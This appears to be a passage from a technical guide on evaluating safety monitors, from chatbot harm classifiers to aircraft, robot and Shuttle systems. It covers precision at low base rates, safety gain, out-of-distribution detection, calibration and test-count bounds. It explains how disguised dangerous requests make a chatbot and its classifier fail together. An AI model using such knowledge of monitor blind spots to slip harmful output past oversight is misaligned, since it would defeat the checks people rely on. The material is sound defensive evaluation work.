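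Accuracy is even less informative here. The classifier classifies about 99.5% of requests correctly, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.99%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) treats accuracy alone as insufficient and distinguishes the correctness of warnings from the share of risks they cover.

The practical effect of 2% precision depends on what happens after a flag. If a human reviewer spends two minutes on each one, the day's flags take about 170 hours to review, which is a full eight-hour shift for 21 people. About one flag in 54 is a genuine case. People who see mostly false alarms tend to become less attentive, as happens with hospital alarms.

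The reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90% of the harmful requests that reach them and wrongly confirm 1% of the safe ones. They then confirm about 85 harmful requests and 50 safe ones, so precision rises to 63%. But the safety layer now misses about 15 harmful requests a day instead of 5.

Low precision doesn't rule out automatic blocking. Nobody has to read the flags, but users have about one safe request in 200 refused. The developers refuse 53 safe requests for each harmful one they stop, which is worthwhile if the harmful requests concern nerve agents but not if they concern swearing.

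The average of 53 shouldn't decide the threshold, however. Suppose a lower threshold would catch two more harmful requests a day but double the false-positive rate to 1%. Each additional catch would then add 2,500 wrongly refused requests. The developers have to decide whether catching one more harmful request justifies that many refusals.

Developers can also combine the two responses by setting two thresholds, blocking the highest scores automatically and sending a middle band to reviewers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) gives a method for choosing both thresholds under a fixed budget for human review. Its formulas count false positives only among the automatic decisions, which assumes that reviewers never mistake a safe case for an unsafe one. A team with tired reviewers should measure their error rate and include it in the calculation.

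### From the monitor to the whole system

The language model refuses some harmful requests by itself, and blocking those adds nothing to safety. If the model refuses 80 of the day's 100 harmful requests, the classifier's 95 detections prevent at most 20 harmful answers. They prevent only 15 if the classifier's five misses are all among the 20 requests that the model would have answered.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that compare the system with and without its monitor. For each input, an engineer gives a safety score S and a mission score M to what happens afterwards. The measures are averages over all inputs:

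safety gain = average of [S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)]

residual hazard = average of [S(with a perfect model) − S(with monitor)]

availability cost = average of [M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)]

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Together they equal the hazard of the unmonitored system. Availability cost is the useful work the system loses because of the monitor.

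The formulas become simple proportions if every uncaught error does the same harm and every false alarm reduces availability by the same amount. Suppose a vision program looks for the runway in 1,000 images taken from a landing aircraft and gets 200 of them wrong. Its monitor rejects 120 of the wrong results and 80 of the 800 correct ones. The safety gain is 120/1,000 = 0.12, the residual hazard is 80/1,000 = 0.08, and the availability cost is 80/1,000 = 0.08. In the older terms, the monitor has a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

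If the engineers then improve the vision program until it gets only 20 images wrong, and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the safety gain drops to 0.012 and the availability cost rises to 0.098. The monitor now discards about eight correct results for every error it stops, even though it is as good a classifier as before. A monitor may therefore stop being worth using when the system it monitors improves.

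The simple counts leave out the effects of errors over time. Guerin and colleagues studied these effects by testing a monitor in a driving simulator, where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked for poor image contrast and implausible jumps in the detected objects, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels, and scored the monitor in two ways.

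| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored image by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with little downside. In driving runs, it prevented only half the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Part of that lost time comes from the experiment's rule of ending each run when the car braked, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated the rest of it. The accident figures also rest on few cases, since 15% of 53 runs is only eight accidents. Still, a real car that brakes for no reason loses more than one image's worth of driving, which the image-by-image score doesn't count.

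A false alarm can reduce safety too. In another test, Guerin and colleagues scored a monitor for drones making emergency landings. The drone's vision program proposes landing sites, and the monitor rejects sites that appear to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone switches off its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on individual sites, but about a third when judged on where the drone finally landed, because it sometimes rejected the only good site.

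These measures depend heavily on the scores that engineers choose. Misreading a 30 speed limit as 20 is much less serious than misreading a stop sign as a speed limit, but the simple counts give both errors equal weight. The formulas are useful because engineers have to write such assumptions down, so a reviewer can dispute them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Developers of monitors for machine vision often train them to recognise unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs unlike the monitored model's training data. They do this because they usually have plenty of ordinary images but few examples of failure, and because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar images. But a monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input raises a false alarm when the model is right about an unfamiliar image, and it misses the error when the model is wrong about an ordinary one.

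The point at which inputs become unfamiliar is also hard to define. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. After the first step, the photographs were plainly different from the training data, but the classifier still got four out of five right.

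They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was easy because they knew which images they had altered or added. Across 27 datasets and two neural networks, they counted how many of the networks' errors the detector would have stopped. It did best when the new images showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, since the network could not classify those correctly. Even then, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the networks also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the images differed in brightness or sharpness, or had been altered to fool the network.

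Real detectors fall well short of that perfect one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why the usual designs can't reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. Some designs measure how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal features. A model trained to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't need features that separate cats from dogs, so its features for a dog are much like those for a cat. With such a model, a standard distance measure distinguished dogs from the training classes with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Other designs flag inputs when the model's confidence is low, but a model may give a wrong answer with high confidence, or have low confidence, with good reason, on a blurred picture of a familiar object.

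*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors that decide which photographs a person detector can be trusted with. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs hardly helped, as the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the photographs they accepted. With a monitor trained on examples of the person detector's own failures, it found 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

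The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the failure monitor learned from labelled failures. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the failure monitor with a simpler one that had the same labels, which reached 69.1%. The advantage shrank on unfamiliar pictures, where the average over six sets, including cartoons, sketches and bad-weather scenes, rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. They conclude that the figure is about 85% for unfamiliar pictures as well, but this contradicts their results. On sketches, two of the detectors of unfamiliar inputs did better than the failure monitor.

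*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic images of runways. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range the system was designed for. The second looked for unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges in the image. The third examined the vision program's internal values for signs of an error. The program was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The right-hand column below follows from the paper's other figures.

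| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejected images that the program got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Signs of error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

A program that rejected images at random would be right 20% of the time. On this measure, the monitor for unfamiliar images was almost worthless, and the monitor for operating limits was only slightly better. Engineers may still want the monitor for operating limits, to reject images from outside the design conditions even when the vision program happens to be right. Together, the three monitors stopped about half the errors and discarded 31% of the images as false alarms. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical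 use.

The monitors' ranking changed on damaged images. Under strong random noise, the vision program failed on 82% of images, and the monitor for signs of error caught only about 6% of those failures. The monitor for unfamiliar images caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image. It also rejected every image under medium blur, where the vision program was still right 58% of the time. Rejecting every image reduces the residual hazard to zero by effectively switching the system off. This may be the correct response to a broken camera, but reviewers shouldn't treat it as evidence that the monitor is good at finding errors.

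In robots too, unfamiliar inputs often don't lead to failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. Its detector recognised changed conditions, such as a new camera angle, with an area under the curve of 0.945. But the robot completed its task in 751 of 1,400 runs under changed conditions, so an alarm on every changed run would wrongly predict failure more than half the time. A separate program predicted failure from the robot's movements and the model's internal values, and reached 0.85 on the same measure after 60 actions. In the full design, this program runs only when the detector has reported a change, so it can't warn of failures under familiar conditions.

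Monitors that predict errors directly seem the better choice where developers have enough examples of failure. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are still useful against conditions that nobody could collect in advance. However, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out, developers can measure such a detector's false-alarm rate but not its detection rate, because they have no representative sample of everything outside its intended use.

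A simple rule is sometimes easier to defend. The same paper describes a hypothetical component approved only for driving in Germany. If half of all use outside its approved conditions happens abroad, and the car detects that it is abroad in 99% of those cases, this check alone catches at least 49.5% of all use outside the approved conditions.

### Time to act

An alarm prevents harm only if the detection delay plus the response time is shorter than the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm. If the gyroscope monitor detects 95 of 100 developing faults but only 60 of them early enough for controllers to switch to a spare, its useful detection rate is 60%.

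Most classification scores ignore how early a monitor detects a failure. For robots, *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) adds time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late detections. The choice of score can change which monitor ranks higher. *ReAP* (2026) tests how well the ReAP monitor and SAFE-MLP tell failed attempts from successful ones when real robots fold a cloth. ReAP scored 0.713 on balanced accuracy, which gives failures and successes equal weight, against 0.688 for SAFE-MLP. On time-weighted accuracy, SAFE-MLP scored higher, with 0.624 against 0.603.

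Computing time adds to the delay. One monitor in the same study took 224 milliseconds per decision, over three times as long as the program that controlled the robot, while ReAP's detector took about 10 milliseconds. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) includes missed deadlines in the risk of the whole system, which is the sum of each hazardous event's probability multiplied by its severity. An accurate detector that often finishes late can therefore leave the system with a higher risk than a less accurate but faster one.

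Waiting for more evidence usually makes a monitor more accurate, and it reduces false alarms in monitors that run continuously. NASA's Inductive Monitoring System scores each gyroscope once a second, or 86,400 times a day. If 0.1% of normal readings set off an alarm, controllers get about 86 false alarms a day per gyroscope. The team can require ten unusual readings in a row before an alarm, which filters out most brief disturbances but adds about ten seconds of delay. That delay matters little for a gyroscope that wears slowly, but it is far too long for a car approaching a pedestrian.

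### Predicting when a part will fail

Some monitors predict how long a part will last instead of raising an alarm. Engineers evaluate these monitors by their prognostic horizon and alpha-lambda accuracy.

The prognostic horizon is the time from the first prediction that falls within a fixed tolerance of the truth to the actual end of life. In the stricter version used here, later predictions must also stay within the tolerance. Alpha-lambda accuracy tests the prediction at one chosen moment, which lambda (λ) sets as a fraction of the time from the first prediction to the end of life. The prediction passes if its error is at most a fraction alpha (α) of the true remaining life.

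Suppose a battery reaches the end of its life at hour 100 and the monitor makes its first prediction at hour 20. The tolerance for the horizon is 5 hours, and α is 10%.

| Time | True remaining life | Predicted remaining life | Within 5 hours? | λ | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 40 | 60 hours | 75 hours | No | 0.25 | No |
| Hour 60 | 40 hours | 43 hours | Yes | 0.5 | Yes |
| Hour 80 | 20 hours | 24 hours | Yes | 0.75 | No |

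If the prediction error stays within 5 hours from hour 60 onwards, the prognostic horizon is 40 hours. That is enough time to get a replacement battery that takes a day to arrive, but not one that takes a week. At hour 80 the prediction is still within 5 hours but fails the alpha-lambda test, because its 4-hour error is too large when only 20 hours remain.

ComputeRUL, Roychoudhury and colleagues' battery program, outputs a spread of simulated failure times. For such programs, engineers can require that a set share of these times, say half, fall within the limits. Neither measure distinguishes a late prediction from an early one unless the engineers set different limits on each side. They usually should, because a battery that dies sooner than predicted does more harm than one taken out of service too soon. If engineers replace the part as soon as the monitor advises it, they never learn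 when it would have failed and can't calculate either measure.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A controller who sees a deviation score of 5 may not know whether to act on it. A monitor is calibrated if its outputs work as probabilities, so that about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% chance of a fault are faulty.

NASA's Meta Monitoring System, an addition to the Inductive Monitoring System, is a step towards measuring what a monitor adds to safety. According to Tech Briefs (2022), the program learns how often each deviation score occurs when the equipment is healthy and when something is wrong. It then calculates how probable a new score would be in each condition, which helps users decide whether an anomaly is a passing disturbance or a lasting problem.

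To calculate the chance of a fault from the two probabilities, the controller also needs the base rate. Suppose scores around 5 occur in 1% of healthy readings and 40% of faulty ones. The chance of a fault after such a score is about 29% if one reading in 100 comes from faulty equipment, but about 0.4% if one in 10,000 does.

Repeated readings strengthen the evidence for a fault. With a base rate of one in 10,000, a second such reading raises the probability of a fault to 14% and a third raises it to 86%, provided the readings are independent. Readings one second apart are rarely independent, because the same vibration may disturb all three, so this calculation overstates the probability of a fault.

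The model of faulty scores is the weak point because it is based on the faults engineers have recorded, which may be few. Tech Briefs reports fewer false positives and false negatives but gives no figures. Classifiers trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases have a similar problem. If such a classifier gives a 99% probability that a case is unsafe, the actual probability is only about 1% when one case in 10,000 is unsafe, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the training mixture.

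Calibration also doesn't make a monitor good at finding faults. If one reading in 100 is faulty, a monitor that reports a 1% chance of a fault for every reading is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help identify which readings are faulty.

### What to ask for in a readiness review

A readiness review should ask the developers for these measurements:

- The detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold they will use, on data that played no part in choosing it. They should give the number of real unsafe cases and the confidence bounds.
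- The expected number of alarms per day and the share that will be right, at the best estimate of the base rate and at rates ten times higher and lower.
- The safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost of the whole system with its real fallback. The comparison should include a monitor that rejects the same share of inputs at random.
- The share of the monitored system's own errors that the monitor catches, separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If people may try to defeat the monitor, the developers should also report results under attack.
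- The share of unsafe cases in which the alarm leaves enough time for the planned response, with computing and human delays included. For a monitor that predicts failures, they should report the prognostic horizon and alpha-lambda accuracy, with tolerances that come from the maintenance schedule.
- A comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies at the base rate expected in use, if anyone will act on the probabilities.

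Developers of monitors for rare faults often won't be able to supply all of these figures. They should say which ones are missing, and reviewers should not accept an area under the curve as a substitute.

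## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The number of real unsafe cases in a test limits what developers can claim about a monitor's miss rate, the share of unsafe cases it fails to flag. Suppose a monitor flags all 300 unsafe cases in its test, so its measured miss rate is zero. A monitor that misses one case in 200 would still have a 22% chance of flagging all 300, so the true miss rate could easily be 0.5%.

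### Tests without a miss

If the true miss rate is p, the monitor flags a single unsafe case with probability 1 − p, and flags n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use the same formula for software that has to handle a series of inputs correctly. To claim a miss rate below p with 95% confidence, a team needs enough tests that a monitor with miss rate p would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

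(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The team therefore needs about 3/p tests, or roughly 300 for a miss rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the chance that this particular monitor meets the claim. That chance also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

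Every miss raises the number of tests required. The middle column below gives the highest miss rate that 300 tests can't rule out at 95% confidence.

| Misses | Upper bound from 300 tests | Tests needed to claim less than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | about 470 |
| 2 | 2.1% | about 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | about 770 |

Two misses in 300 is a measured miss rate of 0.67%, but the true rate could be three times that. The chatbot classifier that caught 90 of 100 dangerous requests has a measured miss rate of 10%, with an upper bound of about 16% on the true rate.

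A team also has to choose the number of tests in advance, because each time it retrains the monitor after a failed test and tries again on 300 new cases, it gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose retraining never helps and every version misses 1% of unsafe cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of catching all 300, so the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50%.

### Representative and independent cases

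*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) sets two conditions for a statistically valid test. Each kind of case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real operation, and the testers must have a sound way to tell whether the system handled it correctly.

Random sampling from real operation meets the first condition, but it is slow when unsafe cases are rare. If 100 of a chatbot's million daily requests are harmful, reviewers would have to label about three million random requests to find 300 harmful ones. They can't save time by reading only the requests the classifier flagged, because those contain none of its misses. For the aircraft fleet that develops 1.5 cracks a year, collecting 300 cracks would take 200 years. Teams therefore write or simulate most of their unsafe cases, and the bound then applies only to cases like those.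 It doesn't apply to attackers who search for whatever the monitor misses, since they don't choose requests at random.

The second condition becomes harder to meet as the claim gets stronger. In a test of 3,000 requests, a labelling error rate of 0.5% produces 15 wrong labels. If these are harmless requests labelled as dangerous, a perfect classifier would appear to miss 15 cases, far too many to support a claimed failure rate of 0.1%.

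Test sets often violate the independence assumption because they contain near-duplicates. Suppose developers write 30 dangerous requests and have a program rephrase each one ten ways. If the classifier always treats the ten versions of a request alike, the 300 tests contain only as much information as 30. A run with no failures then supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tests would support.

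The versions are usually only partly alike. As a rough guide, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests are worth about 55 independent ones, which gives a bound of about 5% on the failure rate. Developers should therefore report both the total number of test cases and the number of separate sources they came from.

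### Very low failure rates

The number of tests needed grows quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.1 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

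*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the airliner standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This standard is less extreme than it sounds, because it still allows about a 10% chance that a single critical system will cause at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

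Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults tend to appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In the testing of a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total running time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program's first six fixes and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

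Butler and Finelli's calculation leaves an exception for systems that can process inputs much faster in testing than they receive them in operation. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A classifier can also score stored requests very quickly, so computing time rarely limits its testing. Its developers are more likely to run out of distinct, correctly labelled unsafe cases.

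According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer starts with no useful beliefs about a system and sees it run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for the same time again before it fails. A record of 1,000 hours without failure therefore gives even odds of another 1,000, but it is little evidence that the system will run for a million.

Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. To support that rate, a monitor would have to detect about 30,000 independent unsafe cases without a miss. Few developers of monitors for rare faults will have that many cases, so any stronger claim has to draw on evidence besides tests.

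### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from its design or the record of similar systems. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But a convenient prior can already contain most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that to believe, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a system typically runs for a million hours before failing, an observer essentially has to believe it at the start.

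Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result for the least favourable prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calls this the "worst case" prior.

Suppose earlier evidence gives an assessor a probability θ that a monitor's miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the developers want to claim a rate below 1%. In the worst case, the favourable probability θ sits at exactly 0.1%, and the rest sits at 1%, where a bad monitor is most likely to pass the tests. After n tests without a miss, the probability that the claim is true is at least

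θ(0.999)ⁿ / [θ(0.999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.99)ⁿ]

| Belief before testing that the rate is at most 0.1% | Clean tests needed for a 95% probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 70% | 232 |
| 90% | 83 |

Good earlier evidence can thus replace most of the tests, but an assessor with only even confidence saves nothing compared with the simple rule of 300. (The comparison is loose, because the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true.)

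The assessor also needs a reason for the 90%. A developer may argue that its training process has always produced good monitors. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five good monitors in a row therefore justify about 86% confidence in the next one, provided it resembles the others. For road vehicles, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative inference to combine road tests with evidence from design and verification. Less evidence of this kind is available for a learned monitor, because its developers can't inspect its weights the way an engineer inspects a design.

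A more cautious prior can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only a few broad features of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, 46,861 are needed.

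A single miss can also make the calculation useless. In the monitor example, the assessor said only that the failure rate was probably between zero and 0.1%. After a miss, the worst case places all of that favourable belief at exactly zero. A miss is impossible at that rate, so the belief no longer helps support the claim, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad find the same effect in the problem they study. They reject the complaint that the result is too conservative, because it follows from how little the assessor was willing to state. The assessor can avoid the problem with evidence that the system is very good but not perfect, which rules out the values near zero that cause it.

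*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* argues that assessors need not assume independence. However, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successful tests accumulate. This is because a long run without failures may come from either a reliable system or a slightly inadequate one whose results tend to repeat. Salako and Muhammad also report that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

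### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor rarely needs a miss rate of one in a billion, because its misses only matter when the monitored system also fails. The chance that both layers fail is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(monitor misses, given that the model failed)

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 1,000, and its monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 5 undetected harmful answers per 100,000 dangerous requests. This is correct only if the monitor also misses 5% of the requests on which the chatbot fails. If it misses 40% of those, there are 40 undetected harmful answers per 100,000.

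A gap this large can arise without any direct link between the model and the monitor, because some requests are hard for both. In the invented example below, a tenth of the dangerous requests are disguised, and the two programs fail independently within each column.

| | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model gives a harmful answer | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
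| Monitor misses | 9,000 | 41,000 | 50,000 |
| Both fail | about 1 | about 373 | about 374 |

The monitor misses 5% of all dangerous requests but 37% of the ones the model answers. Multiplying the overall failure rates of the model and the monitor gives an expected 50 joint failures, in which the model answers a dangerous request and the monitor misses it. The actual number is about 374. Littlewood and Rushby's general formula for the joint failure rate adds the covariance of difficulty, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both, to the product of the two rates. In this example, the covariance is more than six times the product.

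The same pattern has appeared in ordinary software. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli recount, 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and they failed together often enough that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Rushby add that a second version can still help considerably on average, but engineers can't calculate how much by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

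Assuming that the model and monitor fail independently makes the amount of testing needed look far smaller than it is. Under that assumption, a team might support a joint failure rate of 5 in 100,000 with 3,000 failure-free tests of the model and 60 of the monitor. Testing both layers together would take about 60,000 dangerous requests without a joint failure. The team could instead measure how often the monitor misses the model's real failures. This needs only 60 failures, but if the model fails once per 1,000 requests, finding them would take about 60,000 requests.

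The monitor's miss rate on real failures can also rise even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times, and its monitor catches 950 of the failures. The developers use the alarms to fix 90% of the failures it caught. Of the 145 failures that remain, the monitor misses 50, or 34%. If the developers multiply the model's new, lower failure rate by the old 5% miss rate, they will expect the monitor to miss about 7 failures, when it actually misses 50.

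### Where shared failures come from

Some causes of shared failure are easy to find on a system diagram. For example, if one camera feeds both a vision program and its monitor, bad images can make both fail at once. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, strong random noise in the images caused the vision program to fail more often and caused the monitor that checked it for signs of error to miss a larger share of the failures.

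Shared weaknesses can also come from how developers built the components. If a chatbot and its classifier were trained on the same text, both may be weak in a language that the text hardly covers. If developers made the classifier by retraining a copy of the chatbot's base model, it may also inherit that model's misunderstandings. If both were trained to follow the same written policy, any danger that the policy omits will be missing from their training. Developers can reduce these links by using separate data or a different base model, but the same cases can still be hard for two unrelated programs, as the table of disguised requests shows.

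The logic that connects a monitor to its action can fail too. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands. A separate monitor generated low-fuel warnings, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored them unless both fuel computers had reported their own failure, so the monitor depended on the computers it was meant to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

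### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim credibly that it has no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is hardwired and does much less, and it is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

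Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. If B is perfect, the whole system is safe even when A fails. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

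They can multiply the two probabilities here without a covariance term. If A fails on a case, that case is probably hard, so an ordinary second program would be more likely to fail on it too. But the difficulty of a case doesn't affect whether B has a fault.

Doubts about the two channels can still be related, for instance if both teams misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance for such shared causes. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 for A, a 1% chance that B is imperfect and an allowance of one in 100,000, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both channels until the product of the first two figures was one in 100 million, the total would still be about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the allowance. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also examine related beliefs, for a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", in *Modelling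 the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to monitors that might be perfect, but a large learned monitor seldom qualifies. A single failure in the final tests rules out perfection, and a classifier with a 5% miss rate has failed many times. Its probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the bound on the combined failure rate reduces to the failure rate of the model alone. The classifier may still prevent much harm, but its developers have to measure that benefit on the model's real failures.

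Developers would also struggle to prove such a monitor perfect before testing it, because a proof needs an exact statement of what the monitor must detect, and nobody has one for "dangerous request". *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) discusses monitors that learn a program's normal behaviour from its tests and raise an alarm when the program departs from it. An alarm may mean a real error or only a situation that the tests left out. If the second is more likely, Rushby suggests recording the alarm without acting on it.

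To claim that a monitor is perfect, engineers need a short rule that they can check completely, and Littlewood and Rushby want them to take it from the argument for the system's safety. The rule can still be a poor guide to danger. In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor, working as specified, had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

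A simple rule and a learned monitor can work side by side. Suppose a robot arm fails dangerously once in 1,000 tasks, and 60% of these failures take the arm outside a marked area. A switch cuts the power whenever the arm leaves the area, and engineers put the chance of a fault in the switch at 1%. A learned monitor watches for everything else and misses 40% of those failures. If the switch and the learned monitor share no other faults, the expected rate of unstopped failures is at most

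0.001 × (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.000166

or about 17 per 100,000 tasks. Sixteen of the 17 come from failures inside the marked area, where the switch can't help. Making the switch more reliable would therefore achieve almost nothing, and the engineers would do better to improve the learned monitor or find a second rule that covers some of its cases.

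## From recorded data to live operation

A test set contains only cases that somebody has collected or written. In service, a monitor receives whatever arrives, and people react to its alarms. Engineers usually move a monitor from test data to live operation in stages, giving it more influence as the evidence improves.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show | What should send the monitor back |
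|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Whether the monitor would have flagged known events, and how often it alarms on normal data | How people would have responded | A missed event that it should have caught, or too many alarms on normal data |
| Simulated faults | Detection and delay for faults that engineers can describe | Detection of faults nobody foresaw | A missed fault, or an alarm too late to act on |
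| Shadow mode, in which the output triggers nothing | False alarms, missing data and delays in real conditions | The effect of the alarms | More alarms than predicted, or inputs outside the tested range |
| Advice to a human | Whether people understand the alarms and act in time | What happens when nobody checks | Staff who ignore good alarms or obey bad ones |
| Authority to act | The benefit and harm of the whole safety layer | What would have happened without it | Harmful actions, or a change in the inputs or the monitored system |

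The team should convert the entries in the last column to numbers before each stage begins, because after six months of work on a trial, it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing alarm rate.

### Replaying the past

NASA adopted the Inductive Monitoring System in Mission Control partly because of how it performed in two replays of recorded data. Spirkovska, Iverson and colleagues report in *Anomaly Detection for Next-Generation Space Launch Ground Operations* that it found anomalies in the wing data from the Space Shuttle Columbia's last launch, although no single reading had crossed its limit. It also found signs of trouble in data recorded nearly 15 hours before a space station gyroscope failed.

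These results show that the information was in the data. They are weaker evidence that controllers would have benefited, because the engineers knew which launch and which gyroscope to examine. The account gives no alarm rate for uneventful flights, which matters because a monitor that alarmed on every flight would have passed both tests.

A stricter replay includes the uneventful flights, fixes the threshold before anyone looks at the outcome, and trains the monitor only on data from before the event. If engineers split a recording at random, readings taken one second apart end up in both the training and test data, so the monitor is partly tested on what it has already learned.

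### Inserting faults into Shuttle data

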